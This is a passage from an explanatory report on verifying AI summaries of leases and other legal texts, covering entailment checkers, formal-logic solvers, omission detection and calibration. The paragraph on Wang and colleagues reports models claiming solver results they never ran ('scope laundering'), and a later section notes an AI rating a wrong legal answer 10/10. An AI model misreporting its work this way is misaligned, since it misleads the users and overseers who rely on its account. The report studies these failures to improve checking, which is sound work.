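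### Benchmarks and contracts

BillSum, which Kornilova and Eidelman published in 2019, is a standard test for this kind of work. It contains 22,218 bills from the US Congress, each paired with a summary by CRS, and a smaller set from California. Researchers have usually scored a model's summary by how many words and phrases it shares with the official one. This score mostly measures how closely the model writes like CRS. Like the similarity measures that Baral tested, it barely changes when a summary turns a duty into a permission. A BillSum score therefore cannot be converted into an error rate unless someone separately checks each summary against the bill.

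Contracts and consumer terms are closer to the tenant's case, but error rates for them are harder to estimate. The law students' ratings of simplified insurance clauses varied too much to produce an error rate, and Adams's critique of ChatGPT covers only one sentence.

### How well people do the same work

A failure rate for AI is hard to judge without one for people. In early 2024, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission, the country's corporate regulator, had its staff and a Llama 2 model summarise the same five submissions to a parliamentary inquiry. Assessors scored the summaries without being told which were which, and gave the human ones 81% of the available points and the AI ones 47%. The submissions were not binding texts, the sample was tiny and the model was weak even then. The trial is more useful as a template for later ones, because the human score shows that trained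 staff also fell well short of full marks.

The headline figure from the CRS trial included no such comparison. The fair counterpart to the 3% would be the share of analysts' first drafts that pass the same review without changes. That share is surely below 100%, given the analysts' workload. If the 12-person staff wrote all 5,407 summaries in fiscal 2025, each person averaged about 450, or nearly two every working day. CRS publishes its analysts' summaries after whatever review it gives them, while the models' summaries had to pass unedited.

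Analysts sometimes answer only part of a request to keep their answer accurate, which the models in these trials mostly did not do. Donfried told the Committee on House Administration that when a deadline is too short for a full memo with citations, CRS may phone the congressional office, ask what the member most urgently needs to know and answer only that. She said the promise is that "whatever we give you is going to be accurate". A language model asked to summarize a long bill will normally summarize all of it, including the parts it is likely to get wrong.

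We cannot assume that people review AI summaries carefully either. The day before Donfried's hearing, Representative Anna Paulina Luna explained why an amendment summary her office had submitted to the House Rules Committee contained the words "Claude responded". According to FedScoop, she said that "most staff" use AI. Anyone who had carefully compared the summary with the amendment would probably have noticed the phrase and removed it, though its presence does not show that the summary was wrong.

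### What the figures say about the newest models

None of these figures gives the error rate of a model released in late 2026. The studies of legal recall and legal research tested products from 2024 or earlier. The CRS trial is more recent, but it pooled results from two years in which models improved a great deal. Newer models very likely make fewer errors when they summarise a text that the user supplies, but how many fewer is unknown. A high score in mathematics or programming does not show whether a model will keep a proviso when it summarises a lease.

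CRS's next trial may help. Legis1 describes it as a 12-month evaluation in fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, so full results may not arrive until the autumn of 2027. By then the companies will probably have replaced the models behind all five products at least once. Reporting results for each model version, and scoring accuracy separately from style, would be much more useful than another combined pass rate. Other agencies may run similar tests. Wilson (2026), of the nonprofit POPVOX Foundation, asked Congress for $650,000 so that eight congressional support agencies could evaluate AI tools.

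A developer can estimate the error rate herself without waiting for CRS. She can take a random sample of the documents her system will handle, have lawyers check the summaries, and count the ones that would mislead a reader about a right or duty. To say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, she needs about 300 summaries with no such errors, because a system with a 1% error rate would still produce 300 clean summaries about one time in twenty. The result would apply only to the model version she tested and to similar documents. She could infer little from a sample of ordinary leases about errors in summaries of insurance policies, or of the rare lease with unusual terms.

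## Checking each statement against the text

Before releasing a summary to a tenant, a system has to compare it with the lease, usually without a lawyer's help. Checking a sample of summaries shows a developer how often her system makes mistakes, but not whether a particular tenant's summary contains one. The standard method for checking a single summary is an entailment check. A program splits the summary into claims, finds the parts of the lease that bear on each claim, labels each claim as entailed, contradicted or neutral, and combines the labels into a decision.

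### The procedure

A single sentence can contain several claims. "The deposit is £900 and your landlord must return it within ten days" contains two, and the lease may support only the first. When the program splits a sentence into claims, it has to keep each condition in the same claim as the rule it limits. If it splits "You can sublet if your landlord agrees" into "You can sublet" and "Your landlord must agree", the first claim is unsupported even though the original sentence was accurate.

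Even a short claim can be wrong in more than one way. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a summary that says the police ordered Amazon to cease operations, when the source says they investigated Philips and let it carry on. Marking the claim as wrong does not show whether the problem is the company or the order. The researchers had models describe each error in a sentence, which makes the errors easier to correct.

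Next, the program looks for the relevant text. It can pass a short lease to the checker whole, but it has to search longer documents. In *Evaluating LLMs' Assessment of Mixed-Context Hallucination Through the Lens of Summarization*, Qi, Cao and colleagues (2025) worked with news articles and had a model turn each claim into a query to retrieve the best-matching passage. For a contract, one passage is rarely enough. The checker also needs the definition of every defined term in the passage, the clauses it refers to, and the clauses that refer back to it. Ordinary software can collect much of this by looking up capitalised terms and searching for cross-references such as "clause 9".

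A passage can also match the claim but be about something else. Entailment models mostly learn from pairs of sentences that describe the same situation. Chen, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) found in *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference* that these models fail when the claim and the passage may refer to different situations. If a lease also lets the landlord end it on six months' notice, that clause will look like good evidence for a claim about the tenant's right.

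The checker then labels the claim as entailed, contradicted or neutral. The decision to release depends mostly on whether the claim is entailed, because the text doesn't support a contradicted or neutral claim. The difference between those two matters more for repairs, since a contradicted claim needs correcting, while a neutral one may only need a further clause or a stated assumption.

Some systems average the labels into one score. An average is fine for comparing two models over thousands of summaries, but a lease summary with nineteen correct claims and one wrong deadline would score 95%. For a binding text, the system should either remove each claim the checker flags or withhold the whole summary if the checker flags any.

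### The lease summary and the missing proviso

The summary of the invented lease reads "You can leave after two years if you give six months' notice". This is a single claim, because the condition has to stay with the rule. The search should return clause 9, the break clause, and the definitions of "Commencement Date" and "Rent". The word-by-word comparison showed that the claim is neutral, so a strict checker flags it and the system withholds the sentence.

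To isolate the effect of the proviso about unpaid rent, suppose the model had written a better summary: "You can end the lease on the second anniversary of its Commencement Date if you give at least six months' written notice." This claim remains neutral when checked against all of clause 9, because a tenant in arrears could give that notice and still have no right to leave.

Now suppose the lease prints the proviso as a separate paragraph and the search returns only the paragraph before it. The checker still labels the same claim entailed. That label is correct for the passage the checker received, so a better checker would not help. The system cannot tell from the label that the proviso is missing.

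Neither version uses Clause 14, because the summary makes no claim about the charge of three months' rent. Finding clauses that the summary omits takes a different method.

### Trained models, judges and decision models

The oldest kind of checker still in use is a small language model trained on labelled pairs of texts. SummaC (Laban and colleagues, 2022) applied such models to summaries. Its simpler version compared each summary sentence with every source sentence and kept the best score. A summary sentence that states a legal rule but omits its exception can therefore score very well, even if the exception is in the next sentence of the source. MiniCheck (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) trained small models on artificial examples, including claims that needed several source sentences to support them.

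Trained models take little compute to run, but their accuracy depends heavily on their training data. According to *Privacy Washing* (2026), models trained on two standard collections of everyday sentence pairs score above 90% on general tests. One of them scored only 66.34% on the statute law task of a 2023 legal AI competition, where the answers were yes or no and guessing would be right about half the time.

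It also helps to check both that the provision entails the statement and that the statement entails the provision, which catches duties that have become permissions. Baral ran a trained entailment model on the edited Quebec statutes. On the paper's discrimination measure, each direction alone scored between 77% and 78%, and the two together scored 93.3%. The reverse check, from statement to provision, suits claims that restate a single provision.

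A general-purpose language model can also judge whether the text supports a claim. It receives the text, the claim and an instruction, and returns a label, often with an explanation. It needs no special training and can process a long contract at once. Its main weakness is that it may rely on facts from its training instead of the text. Qi and colleagues inserted true facts into news summaries, such as the fact that Belfast is a city in the United Kingdom, and found that models were particularly poor at detecting that these were not in the source.

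Peisakhovsky and colleagues also found that their judge models accepted true statements that the source did not contain. The models made the opposite mistake too, reporting missing details as errors even after being told to check only what the summary stated. The best of the four models reached an F1 score of 0.67, which combines precision (the share of flagged items that are real errors) and recall (the share of real errors that are flagged). These models are now old, and the summaries were not legal. Still, a model that has learned what leases usually provide may accept a common term in a summary even when the lease being summarized does not contain it.

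Decision models score fixed options instead of producing text. Jev, from the company TypeSafe AI, takes a document and a question with options such as entailed, contradicted and neutral, and returns a probability for each option. In *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026) tested it on 37 datasets, including LLM-AggreFact, a collection of claims and source documents released with MiniCheck. Jev's average accuracy on LLM-AggreFact, with supported and unsupported claims weighted equally, was 78.6%, ranging from 59.8% to 90.6% across its eleven parts. The researchers got the same kind of output from ordinary open-weight models by reading off the probability of each option's code as the next token.

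A probability lets a developer set a stricter threshold than "more likely than not", if the probabilities are well calibrated. Jev accepts about 32,000 tokens at a time, so a long lease would have to be split into parts, and the search step would matter again.

### Translating clauses into logic

Another approach is to translate the clause and the claim into formal logic and give them to a solver, a program that checks whether a set of formulas can all be true together. For the improved lease summary, let N stand for "the tenant gives six months' written notice", R for "she has paid all rent due" and T for "she may end the lease on the second anniversary". Clause 9 becomes "if N and R, then T", and the claim becomes "if N, then T".

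The solver tests for entailment by checking whether the clause can be true while the claim is false. It can if the tenant has given notice but owes rent and may not leave (N true, R and T false), so the clause does not entail the claim. The solver then tests for contradiction by checking whether both can be true. They can, for example when N, R and T all hold. The claim is therefore neutral. If the translation leaves out R, the clause and the claim become the same formula, and the solver reports entailment, which is correct for the formulas but not for the original clause.

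Wang and colleagues compared this approach with simpler ones on their strictly relabelled examples from non-disclosure agreements. In plain classification, a model received the annotation guidelines and returned a label. In the formal approach, the model first picked out the relevant clauses, matched terms with the same meaning, and translated the clauses and the claim, with any assumptions they needed, into logic. Then either the model gave the label itself, under instructions to run a solver called Z3, or the researchers ran Z3.

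| Model | Plain classification | Model reasoning over formal logic | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 83.0% | 74.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4% | 64.2% | 45.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% | 65.3% | 60.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1% | 69.1% | 48.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9% | 58.6% | 42.1% |

Always choosing the most common label would have scored 48%. Formal logic helped Claude greatly, but DeepSeek and GPT-OSS did better with plain classification. Claude's accuracy was 53.2% when it received the same long instructions but had to return only a label, so its gain did not come from the instructions' length.

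Accuracy counts all errors equally, but readers are harmed mainly when the checker passes a claim that the text does not support. The most common error under plain classification was of this kind, with a neutral claim labelled as entailed. This happened in 20.3% of Claude's examples under plain classification and 3.9% with the solver. The rate also fell by more than half for each of the other models. The solver's most common error was labelling an entailed claim as neutral, which deprives the reader of a supported sentence. The solver might therefore suit a system designed to withhold too much rather than too little, despite its lower accuracy.

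With the solver, Claude's true rate of wrongly passed claims may be higher than 3.9%, because its 74.5% accuracy implies errors in 25.5% of examples, while the errors that the paper lists by type add up to only 12%. For some other models, part of the drop may come from code that never ran. After three rounds of repairs, 28.7% of Llama's outputs and 23.6% of DeepSeek's were still unusable.

The paper also found that models often reported a result without having run the solver. They would label a claim entailed or contradicted when running the code gave neutral. Wang and colleagues call this "scope laundering", because it makes an informal guess look like a proof. The rate ranged from 15.3% for GPT-OSS to 52.5% for Qwen. Excluding invalid inputs lowers Qwen's rate to 28.6%. To prevent this, the system should run the solver itself and ignore the model's account of the result.

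Even a genuine solver result proves only that the label follows from the formulas. In one example, an agreement required each party to return materials on request, and the model's translation added permissions and continuing duties that the agreement did not contain. The solver could not detect these additions. Someone who reads formal logic could, but few tenants or housing advisers know how to read it.

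### Tests on contracts

The main test of checkers on contracts is ContractNLI, from which Wang and colleagues took their examples. It pairs each of its non-disclosure agreements with the same 17 claims, one of which is that the recipient may keep some information after returning the rest. Koreeda and Manning (2021) found in *ContractNLI* that "negations by exceptions" make the task harder. In these, a clause states a rule and then limits it with an exception, much as the proviso in the lease does. They also found that choosing the right label is much harder than finding the relevant passage.

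In *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran Jev and nine language models on the 123 agreements reserved for testing, which yield 2,091 judgments. Accuracy ranged from 74.2% for a small Qwen model to 83.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-6 Astra, one of the most capable models in the study, scored 81.8%, taking about 21 seconds and costing about nine cents per agreement. Jev scored 77.4%, taking just over a second per agreement and costing about 1/400 as much as GPT-6 Astra.

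In *Breaking Bureaucracy*, Baratov, van Stein and Verberne (2026) retrained Koreeda and Manning's small, much older entailment model, which then outperformed all ten open-weight language models they compared it with. It scored 86.9% on the same agreements, while the best language model, Gemma-4 26B, scored 81.2%, or 82.7% in a different setup. But the small model had been trained on hundreds of other agreements with the same 17 claims. The claims in a lease summary will be new to a checker, so this advantage probably would not carry over.

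The small model had also learned how the annotators draw the line between entailed and neutral. When Wang and colleagues relabelled their sample under strict rules, roughly a quarter of the labels changed. Some of the newer models' "errors" may therefore be disagreements about the standard, and a score of 82% does not mean that the model misread the contract 18% of the time. A developer has to decide which standard her checker should apply and test it against labels that follow that standard.

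The overall score also doesn't show which kinds of errors a model makes. On one claim from each of 93 agreements, Jev correctly labelled 92% of the contradictions but only 60% of the neutral claims, which the agreement did not settle. Claude Sonnet 5 correctly labelled 66% of the contradictions and 85% of the neutral claims. When Sonnet labels a contradiction neutral, it does no harm because the system withholds the claim either way, but it is a problem when Jev labels a neutral claim entailed.

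Asking the same model several times did little to help. Zhang and colleagues put each of the 93 claims to four models twelve times, varying how many other claims the request showed and the order in which the model had to answer. Jev gave the same answer every time for 84 claims, but 17 of those answers were wrong. Sonnet did so for 76 claims, and six of those answers were wrong. Taking the majority of three answers changed accuracy by −1.0 to +0.4 percentage points, which is within the margin of error.

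The request format mattered, though. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 14 of 90 answers when it had to label the claim in question last instead of first, and 12 of those went from right to wrong. A developer should therefore test her checker with the request format the finished system will use.

In *CLAUSE*, a second contract test with a less specific task, a model received an original or altered contract and had to say whether it contained any discrepancy. Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025), in *Better Call CLAUSE*, produced over 7,500 altered contracts from ContractNLI and CUAD, a collection of commercial contracts. They planted five types of flaw: ambiguities, omissions, misused terms, structural faults and inconsistencies. Each type had one version that conflicted with the rest of the contract and one that conflicted with the law, making ten kinds in all.

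Gemini 2.5 Flash found more than 90% of the altered CUAD contracts, but its precision was only about 49%. Since roughly half of the contracts were altered, these figures imply that it also flagged around 95% of the originals, so its answers were almost no help in telling the two apart. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on CUAD was between 32% and 36%, worse than random guessing. Some original contracts may contain real discrepancies, which would make these scores too low, and all four models in the study are old. Even so, the results are a reason to ask a checker about specific claims rather than whether a document has "any problems". Similarly, Peisakhovsky and colleagues found that models missed more errors in summaries when they were asked first whether a summary had any error and only then looked for individual ones.

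### Tests on case law

Checking a claim against a judgment works the same way as checking it against a contract, although a judgment reports arguments and earlier rulings as well as the court's own decision. *When Citations Mislead?* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) introduces PARCEL, a test built from 85 decisions that the New York Court of Appeals issued in 2024 and 2025. Its claims imitate the short notes that lawyers put after a citation, such as "(holding that …)". A language model wrote 849 claims that the decisions support, then altered them to produce claims that a decision refutes or does not address, for a total of 3,396. Seven models labelled every claim with the full decision in their input.

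Six of the seven models were right at least 90% of the time, and Gemini 3 Flash reached 97%. That model had extracted the real notes on which the claims were based and apparently wrote the claims too, which may have helped it. Across all seven, the models accepted 4.3% of refuted claims as supported, compared with 15.4% of claims that the decision did not address. Llama 3.3 accepted 49% of the claims that the decision did not address. The models wrongly flagged 2.2% of supported claims.

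The results by type of alteration are more relevant to the lease. When a claim changed a condition, such as from "admissible if" to "admissible regardless of", the models labelled it correctly 97% of the time. This suggests that they can handle conditions well when they have the whole text. But "regardless of" explicitly contradicts the condition, whereas the lease summary never mentions rent. Its claim is therefore neutral, a kind that the models caught less often. They did worst, at 72%, on claims that added a plausible precedent the decision never cited.

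Demir and Canbaz examined the 27 claims that at least six models got wrong. In one, a decision mentioned only a breach of "Vehicle and Traffic Law § 600 (2) (a)", and the claim described the case as one of leaving the scene of a personal injury accident. The section does cover that offence, but the decision does not say so, and the benchmark counts it as an error that most models accepted the claim. But a plain-language summary is supposed to explain section numbers, so a system that summarises law should give its checker the text of the section instead of forbidding the explanation.

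Only eight claims were misjudged by all seven models, while 290 were misjudged by three or more. Different models therefore make different mistakes, and asking a second model may help more than asking the first one again. Requiring both models to approve a claim lets fewer wrong claims through, but it also flags more correct ones.

PARCEL gives the checker the correct court decision, but *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) makes it find the sources itself. Most of the 1,300 test items are excerpts from briefs to US federal appeal courts, in which the researchers planted citations of nonexistent cases, mismatched case names, wrong page numbers, altered quotations and misstated holdings. The rest are case holdings written by language models. These are tests of citations, not summaries, but altered quotations and misstated holdings could equally occur in a summary.

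GPT-5, with access to a legal database and up to 30 steps per excerpt, found 84.4% of the planted errors, but only 40.8% of its flags were correct. Claude Code with Opus 4.8 found fewer of the errors (62.8%), but 76.1% of its flags were correct. GPT-5 caught 95% of altered quotations and 83% of misstated content, but only 53% of wrong page numbers, partly because free databases often lack page numbers.

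Many false flags came from gaps in the sources. The test set contained 132 correct citations that a lookup in CourtListener, a free database, did not find. GPT-5 flagged a quarter of them as errors, and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged two thirds. A checker for leases would have the same problem if the tenant uploaded the lease without its schedules. It should report that it could not find the relevant text, rather than that the text does not support the claim.

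### From single claims to whole summaries

Even a small error rate per claim can make it likely that a summary contains an error. Suppose a summary makes 20 claims, each with an independent 5% chance of being wrong. The chance that all 20 are right is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so about 64% of such summaries would contain at least one error if left unchecked.

A checker might catch 90% of wrong claims and flag 5% of right ones. If 5% of claims are wrong, the chance that a claim is wrong and goes unnoticed is 0.5%. If the system removes every flagged claim, about 9.5% of summaries with 20 claims still contain an error (1 − 0.995²⁰, assuming errors are independent). The system removes nearly two claims per summary on average, and slightly more than half of those are right. Removing a right claim can also do harm if the claim told the reader about a duty.

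The stricter rule is to withhold the whole summary if the checker flags any claim. Each claim has a 9.25% chance of being flagged (4.5% for wrong claims plus 4.75% for right ones), so the system blocks about 86% of summaries (1 − 0.9075²⁰), including 64% of those with no errors. The summaries it releases are no more accurate, since about 10% still contain an error. Only 1.5% of all requests end with a wrong summary, because so few end with any summary.

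A better summarising model would not solve this on its own. If 1% of claims were wrong, 18% of unchecked summaries would contain an error, and removing flagged claims would cut that to 2%. The stricter rule would still block 70% of summaries, mostly because of false flags. The checker's false-flag rate would also have to fall to 1% to bring that down to about 32%. The average rate in PARCEL was 2.2%, with the right document supplied.

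Real errors are not independent either. A model that misreads "Commencement Date" may get every claim about dates wrong, so the errors concentrate in fewer summaries than the calculation assumes. The checker's misses can cluster too, especially if the same model writes and checks the summary, with the same biases about what leases contain. The checker could then catch 90% of the errors in a benchmark but a much smaller share of those in the summaries it is used to check. PARCEL, *CLAUSE* and most of the citation test rely on errors that researchers or their software planted, so a developer should measure the catch rate on mistakes her own summariser has made.

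## Detecting what a summary leaves out

An entailment check tests only the statements a summary makes, so it can't detect what the summary leaves out. For example, every sentence in a lease summary can be true even if the summary omits a clause that could leave the tenant owing three months' rent.

### Three omissions in one lease

If a summary of the break clause in the invented lease drops the proviso about unpaid rent, a strict checker that reads all of clause 9 will flag the sentence.

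Suppose the summary gives the terms of clause 9 correctly, including the proviso, but the lease also has a clause 22: "The Tenant may not exercise the right in clause 9 while any part of the Property is sublet." Clause 9 alone entails the summary's sentence, but the lease as a whole does not, because a tenant with a subtenant could meet every stated condition and still have no right to leave. The checker catches the omission only if its search step retrieves clause 22. A search for "clause 9" would find it here, but would miss it if the drafter had instead written "no right to end this Lease early applies while any part of the Property is sublet".

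A summary can correctly state how a tenant may end a lease early but omit clause 14, which charges three months' rent for doing so. Checking each statement in the summary against the full lease would not detect this omission, even if the checker made no errors, because every statement is correct.

### Checking from the source to the summary

To find a missing duty, a system has to reverse the check and treat the summary as the source text. It first lists what the reader needs to know from the lease. One item on a tenant's list would be "If you use the break clause, you must pay three months' rent". The system then tests whether the summary supports each item.

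In *FineSurE*, Song, Su and colleagues (2024) score a summary's completeness against a list of key facts, which are short sentences that each carry one piece of information. A language model decides which key facts a reader could infer from the summary, and completeness is the share of listed facts that it finds. In their worked example, a summary covers three of four key facts, so its completeness is 75%, although only one of its three sentences is factually correct. The researchers think people are best placed to write the list because they know the priorities of their field, but a model can write one if necessary.

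Scoring a summary by the percentage of key facts it includes gives every fact equal weight. A lease summary with nineteen of twenty key facts scores 95% whether it omits the charge in clause 14 or the landlord's company number. A system therefore has to identify the missing fact before it can decide whether to release the summary.

*Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (Farzi, Dietz and Lewis, 2026) describes a prototype that shows lawyers what a summary leaves out of a deposition, the transcript of sworn testimony a witness gives before a trial. A model extracts a list of facts from the transcript, with page and line numbers, and marks each fact as fully present, partly present or missing in the summary. Clicking on a citation opens the passage in the transcript. The tool also checks the summary's statements against the testimony, but leaves all edits to the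 lawyer. In one example, a summary puts the value of a life insurance policy at $10 million, but the cited passage gives the amount without mentioning life insurance, so the tool marks the citation as insufficient.

Farzi and colleagues set the tool up with nine transcripts averaging about 3,760 lines, but they don't report testing its accuracy or whether it improves lawyers' work. The design would suit a lease if it used clause numbers instead of pages and lines. But a tenant would need more help than a lawyer, because she may not know which missing facts she can safely ignore.

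### An experiment with clinical notes

The most thorough test of whether models notice omissions comes from medicine. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) studies notes of medical consultations, which AI tools now draft from the conversation. A language model acting as a judge compares the note with the transcript and flags problems.

The researchers needed notes with known gaps. They could not treat clinicians' notes as complete, because all 98 they audited differed from the transcript in at least one material way. So they had models extract a list of facts from each transcript, audited the lists, and repaired the notes to match. They then made 500 pairs, each with a repaired note and a copy containing one error. In 298 pairs the copy omitted a fact, and in the other 202 it added a false fact or altered an existing one. The main test used 495 of these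 pairs.

The researchers tested eight versions of the judge, varying whether the instructions mentioned completeness as well as accuracy, whether the judge gave a yes-or-no answer or a score out of ten, and whether it answered once or eight times. They measured how often each version rated the flawed copy below the repaired one, counting ties as half, so random guessing would score 0.5. The eight versions scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered facts, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions. Two versions rerun with a Gemini model showed the same gap.

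In ordinary use, a judge sees one note and has no complete version to compare it with. The version that had done best on the pairs flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of complete ones, a difference within the margin of error. The yes-or-no versions told to look for omissions flagged 40% to 42% of the incomplete notes, but also 32% of the complete ones. Changing the wording, taking more votes and running an automated search for better prompts all failed to produce a usable detector. Giving the judge more room to reason improved its detection of omissions somewhat, but it also improved its detection of added facts, so the gap between the two did not close.

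Fox and colleagues explain the gap by noting that a judge can check a false statement against the transcript, but an omission leaves no statement to check. They replace the question "Is anything missing?" with questions about particular facts. One model lists the facts in the transcript without seeing the note, another removes weak items and grades the rest by severity, and the judge decides for each fact whether the note contains it. The system flags the note if any critical fact is absent. This pipeline caught 24.6% of the incomplete notes and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the complete ones.

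A single prompt that told the model to list the facts and then check them, with enough room to do so, caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. It cost about five cents a note, compared with 45 cents for the pipeline. However, it returned only a score, while the pipeline identified the missing fact.

Asking the judge for a separate verdict on each fact helped more than giving it the list of facts. On a held-out set of pairs, adding the list but still asking for one overall score raised the ordinary judge's result on omissions from 0.57 to 0.63. Separate verdicts raised it to 0.79. Averaging those verdicts into a completeness score lost most of the benefit, because one missing fact among about 38 barely changes the average. At a false-alarm rate of 2.1%, the average caught 7.6% of incomplete notes, while the rule about critical facts caught 20.6%.

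The pipeline was worse than the ordinary judges at spotting added or altered facts, so it would have to run alongside an entailment check. It also missed all 57 omissions in which the note restated the omitted fact elsewhere. That weakness should matter less for a short lease summary, which rarely repeats a point.

Results were less clear-cut on real notes. The researchers ran both methods on 261 notes from commercial products, and a review panel had verified omissions in 87 of them. The pipeline flagged 52% of the notes with omissions and 22% of the notes the panel had cleared, while the single prompt flagged 85% and 44%, respectively. With a new threshold, the single prompt caught 32% of the notes with omissions at a false-alarm rate of 5%. A developer would likewise have to set her threshold using real summaries of the kind her system writes.

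Even a good detector gives weak reassurance when it flags nothing. Suppose 30% of lease summaries omit an important duty, and the single prompt works as well on them as it did on the constructed notes. About 22% of the summaries it passes would still omit an important duty (0.3 × 0.631 / (0.3 × 0.631 + 0.7 × 0.938)).

### Omissions in legal summaries

Tests on legal texts show a similar pattern, though none is as carefully controlled. In *TriBench-Ko*, thirteen models judged candidate summaries of Korean court decisions. They averaged 86% accuracy when the false summaries contained invented material, but only 60% when they omitted legally necessary material. Always giving the more common answer would have scored 58% on the omission task. The strongest models gave yes and no answers about equally often across the benchmark, so a tendency to approve everything does not explain their failures.

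The summaries in the omission test came from only eleven source items, and the models had to reply with a single word, so they could not list the facts first. The clinical judges also did badly under this constraint. Newer models that work through a list of the facts would probably do better.

In another test, Roy Choudhury and colleagues deleted terms from the contracts themselves, and omissions were no harder to detect than other flaws. But the four older models they tested did so poorly on every type of flaw that the result is weak evidence.

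The list of facts can itself have gaps. *GAVEL* (Dou, Mamut and Xu, 2026) used a 26-item checklist to compare twelve models' summaries of records from 100 US civil rights cases with experts' summaries. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 67% for precision (how much of its checklist information matched the experts') and 55% for recall (how much of the experts' information it included), even though its instructions defined every item. It did worst on settlements, scoring 0.12, 0.11 and 0 out of 1 on the three items about them. Only eight of the cases had settlement terms, and the terms usually came near the end of the documents.

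An unusual charge near the end of a lease is easy to miss, and a model that overlooks it when summarising may do so again when listing the key facts. Reading the records in small portions and updating the checklist after each one raised recall by 28 points on average over the leading models' summaries. It also let wrong entries build up, so a system that works this way should check each entry against the clause it came from. Dou and colleagues got better results by asking about each item separately than by asking for all 26 at once.

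### Whose rights and duties count

Someone has to decide what goes on the list, and that depends on the reader. A tenant who may want to leave needs the date, the notice period, the condition about rent and the charge in clause 14. Her landlord needs to know when the flat could become empty and how late a notice can arrive and still count. A bank that has lent against the building wants to know whether the rent could stop before the landlord has repaid the loan.

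A lease summary is complete for the tenant or the landlord if it includes every clause that affects that reader's rights and duties. This test doesn't work for a bank reading the summary, because the bank is not a party to the lease and a missing clause would not change what the lease allows or requires it to do. The bank's summary has to cover what matters to the decision the bank is making.

Even lawyers who know which party they are reading for find it hard to rate how important a sentence is. In a pilot for *What to Read in a Contract?*, Sancheti, Garimella and colleagues (2022) asked for ratings of lease sentences from 0 to 5, but the raters agreed poorly. They then showed lawyers four sentences at a time and asked which mattered most and least to a named party. This worked better, and across 3,300 sentences from 11 leases, rankings built from separate halves of the answers had a correlation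 of 0.66.

The lawyers ranked prohibitions above duties in 54% of comparisons for tenants, and rights above prohibitions in 56% for landlords. These preferences are slight, so a clause's type only weakly predicts its importance. The lawyers said they also considered whether a liability was capped and how likely it was to arise.

The researchers trained a system on these rankings to pick out each party's most important duties, rights and prohibitions. It beat general-purpose summarising methods but skipped sentences that name neither party. For example, it skipped a requirement that the apartment "be handed over freshly renovated" when the lease ends. The tenant has to do the renovating, but the passive wording doesn't name the tenant.

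Written criteria also help. In the clinical study, two models grading the severity of the same details agreed barely more than chance would predict (kappa 0.18). A different pair using a written rubric reached 0.66. For leases, a rubric might class a fact as critical if a tenant who didn't know it could lose her home, a right with a deadline, or more than a month's rent.

A system can also learn from what experts have included in their own summaries. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on hospital summaries that clinicians wrote before language models were in wide use. The model predicts which sentences of a patient's record a clinician would include and flags any missing from an AI summary, at 3 to 13 cents per summary. The Congressional Research Service's bill summaries could be used to train a legal version, but they are written for Congress, not for the people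 a law would bind. A model trained on past practice is also likely to give too little weight to a clause that few earlier documents contained.

Tailoring a summary to its reader can also slant it. In *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025) had models summarise 200 Swiss court decisions for judges, prosecutors and lawyers on either side. The summaries for opposing lawyers were more selective about the facts than the neutral ones, even when the instructions asked for balance. Some slant was to be expected, because those instructions also asked for arguments that supported the lawyer's client. A summary for a tenant should include whatever affects her, whether or not it favours her. For example, she needs to know about the charge in clause 14 before she gives notice.

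### Fixed checklists

A lawyer can partly settle in advance what a summary should cover by writing a list of questions for each type of document and reader. A tenant's list might include what she must do by a certain date, what she must pay and when, which exceptions limit her rights, and what happens if she breaks a term. The question about payments should lead to clause 14. If the lease has no term that answers a question, the system can record that, so no one mistakes a blank for an answer.

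Ready-made lists exist for some documents. *Towards Reliable Retrieval in RAG Systems for Large Legal Datasets* (2025) includes a summary template for non-disclosure agreements, covering the parties, the recipient's obligations and the exceptions that permit disclosure. The commercial contracts in CUAD come with 41 categories, which *LegalHalluLens* (2026) groups into numbers, dates, obligations and basic facts. The categories include caps on liability, renewal terms and termination for convenience, but none is specifically about rent, repairs or a deposit, so a tenant needs a list written for residential leases. Clause 14, for example, might fit under "Liquidated Damages" or "Post-Termination Services", or a model might assign it to neither.

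No fixed list covers everything. In the civil rights cases, 78% of the experts' summaries contained facts outside the 26 items, with an average of 6.8 such facts per summary. The system can fill some of the gaps by also adding to the list the related clauses that its cross-reference search finds for the entailment checker. Clause 14 would go on the list because it mentions clause 9, and no one would have to judge its importance. The system could still miss an unusual duty that fits no heading and refers to no other clause, and the tenant would have no reason to look for it.

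## Confidence scores, calibration and guarantees

A confidence score is a number meant to show how likely a checker is to be right when it labels a claim "entailed". If wrong claims usually score lower than right ones, a system can release the claims that score above a threshold and withhold the rest.

### Where a confidence score comes from

The confidence score that takes the least compute comes from the model's own token probabilities. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in a sentence gives the probability of that exact sentence. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues point out in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (2024) that this probability depends heavily on length. A sentence of 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.95, scores only 0.36 even if every word is right. An accurate sentence can also score low because there are many other good ways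 to write it.

A developer can instead ask the model to rate its confidence, but these ratings are often too high. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) measured how often three AI tools gave wrong answers to legal questions with high confidence. The rate was 31.7% for Meta AI, 15.0% for Perplexity and 6.7% for ChatGPT. In one case, Meta AI rated its confidence 10 out of 10 for an answer that treated the question of whether a 2018 amendment applied retrospectively as settled and missed the later recall of an earlier ruling.

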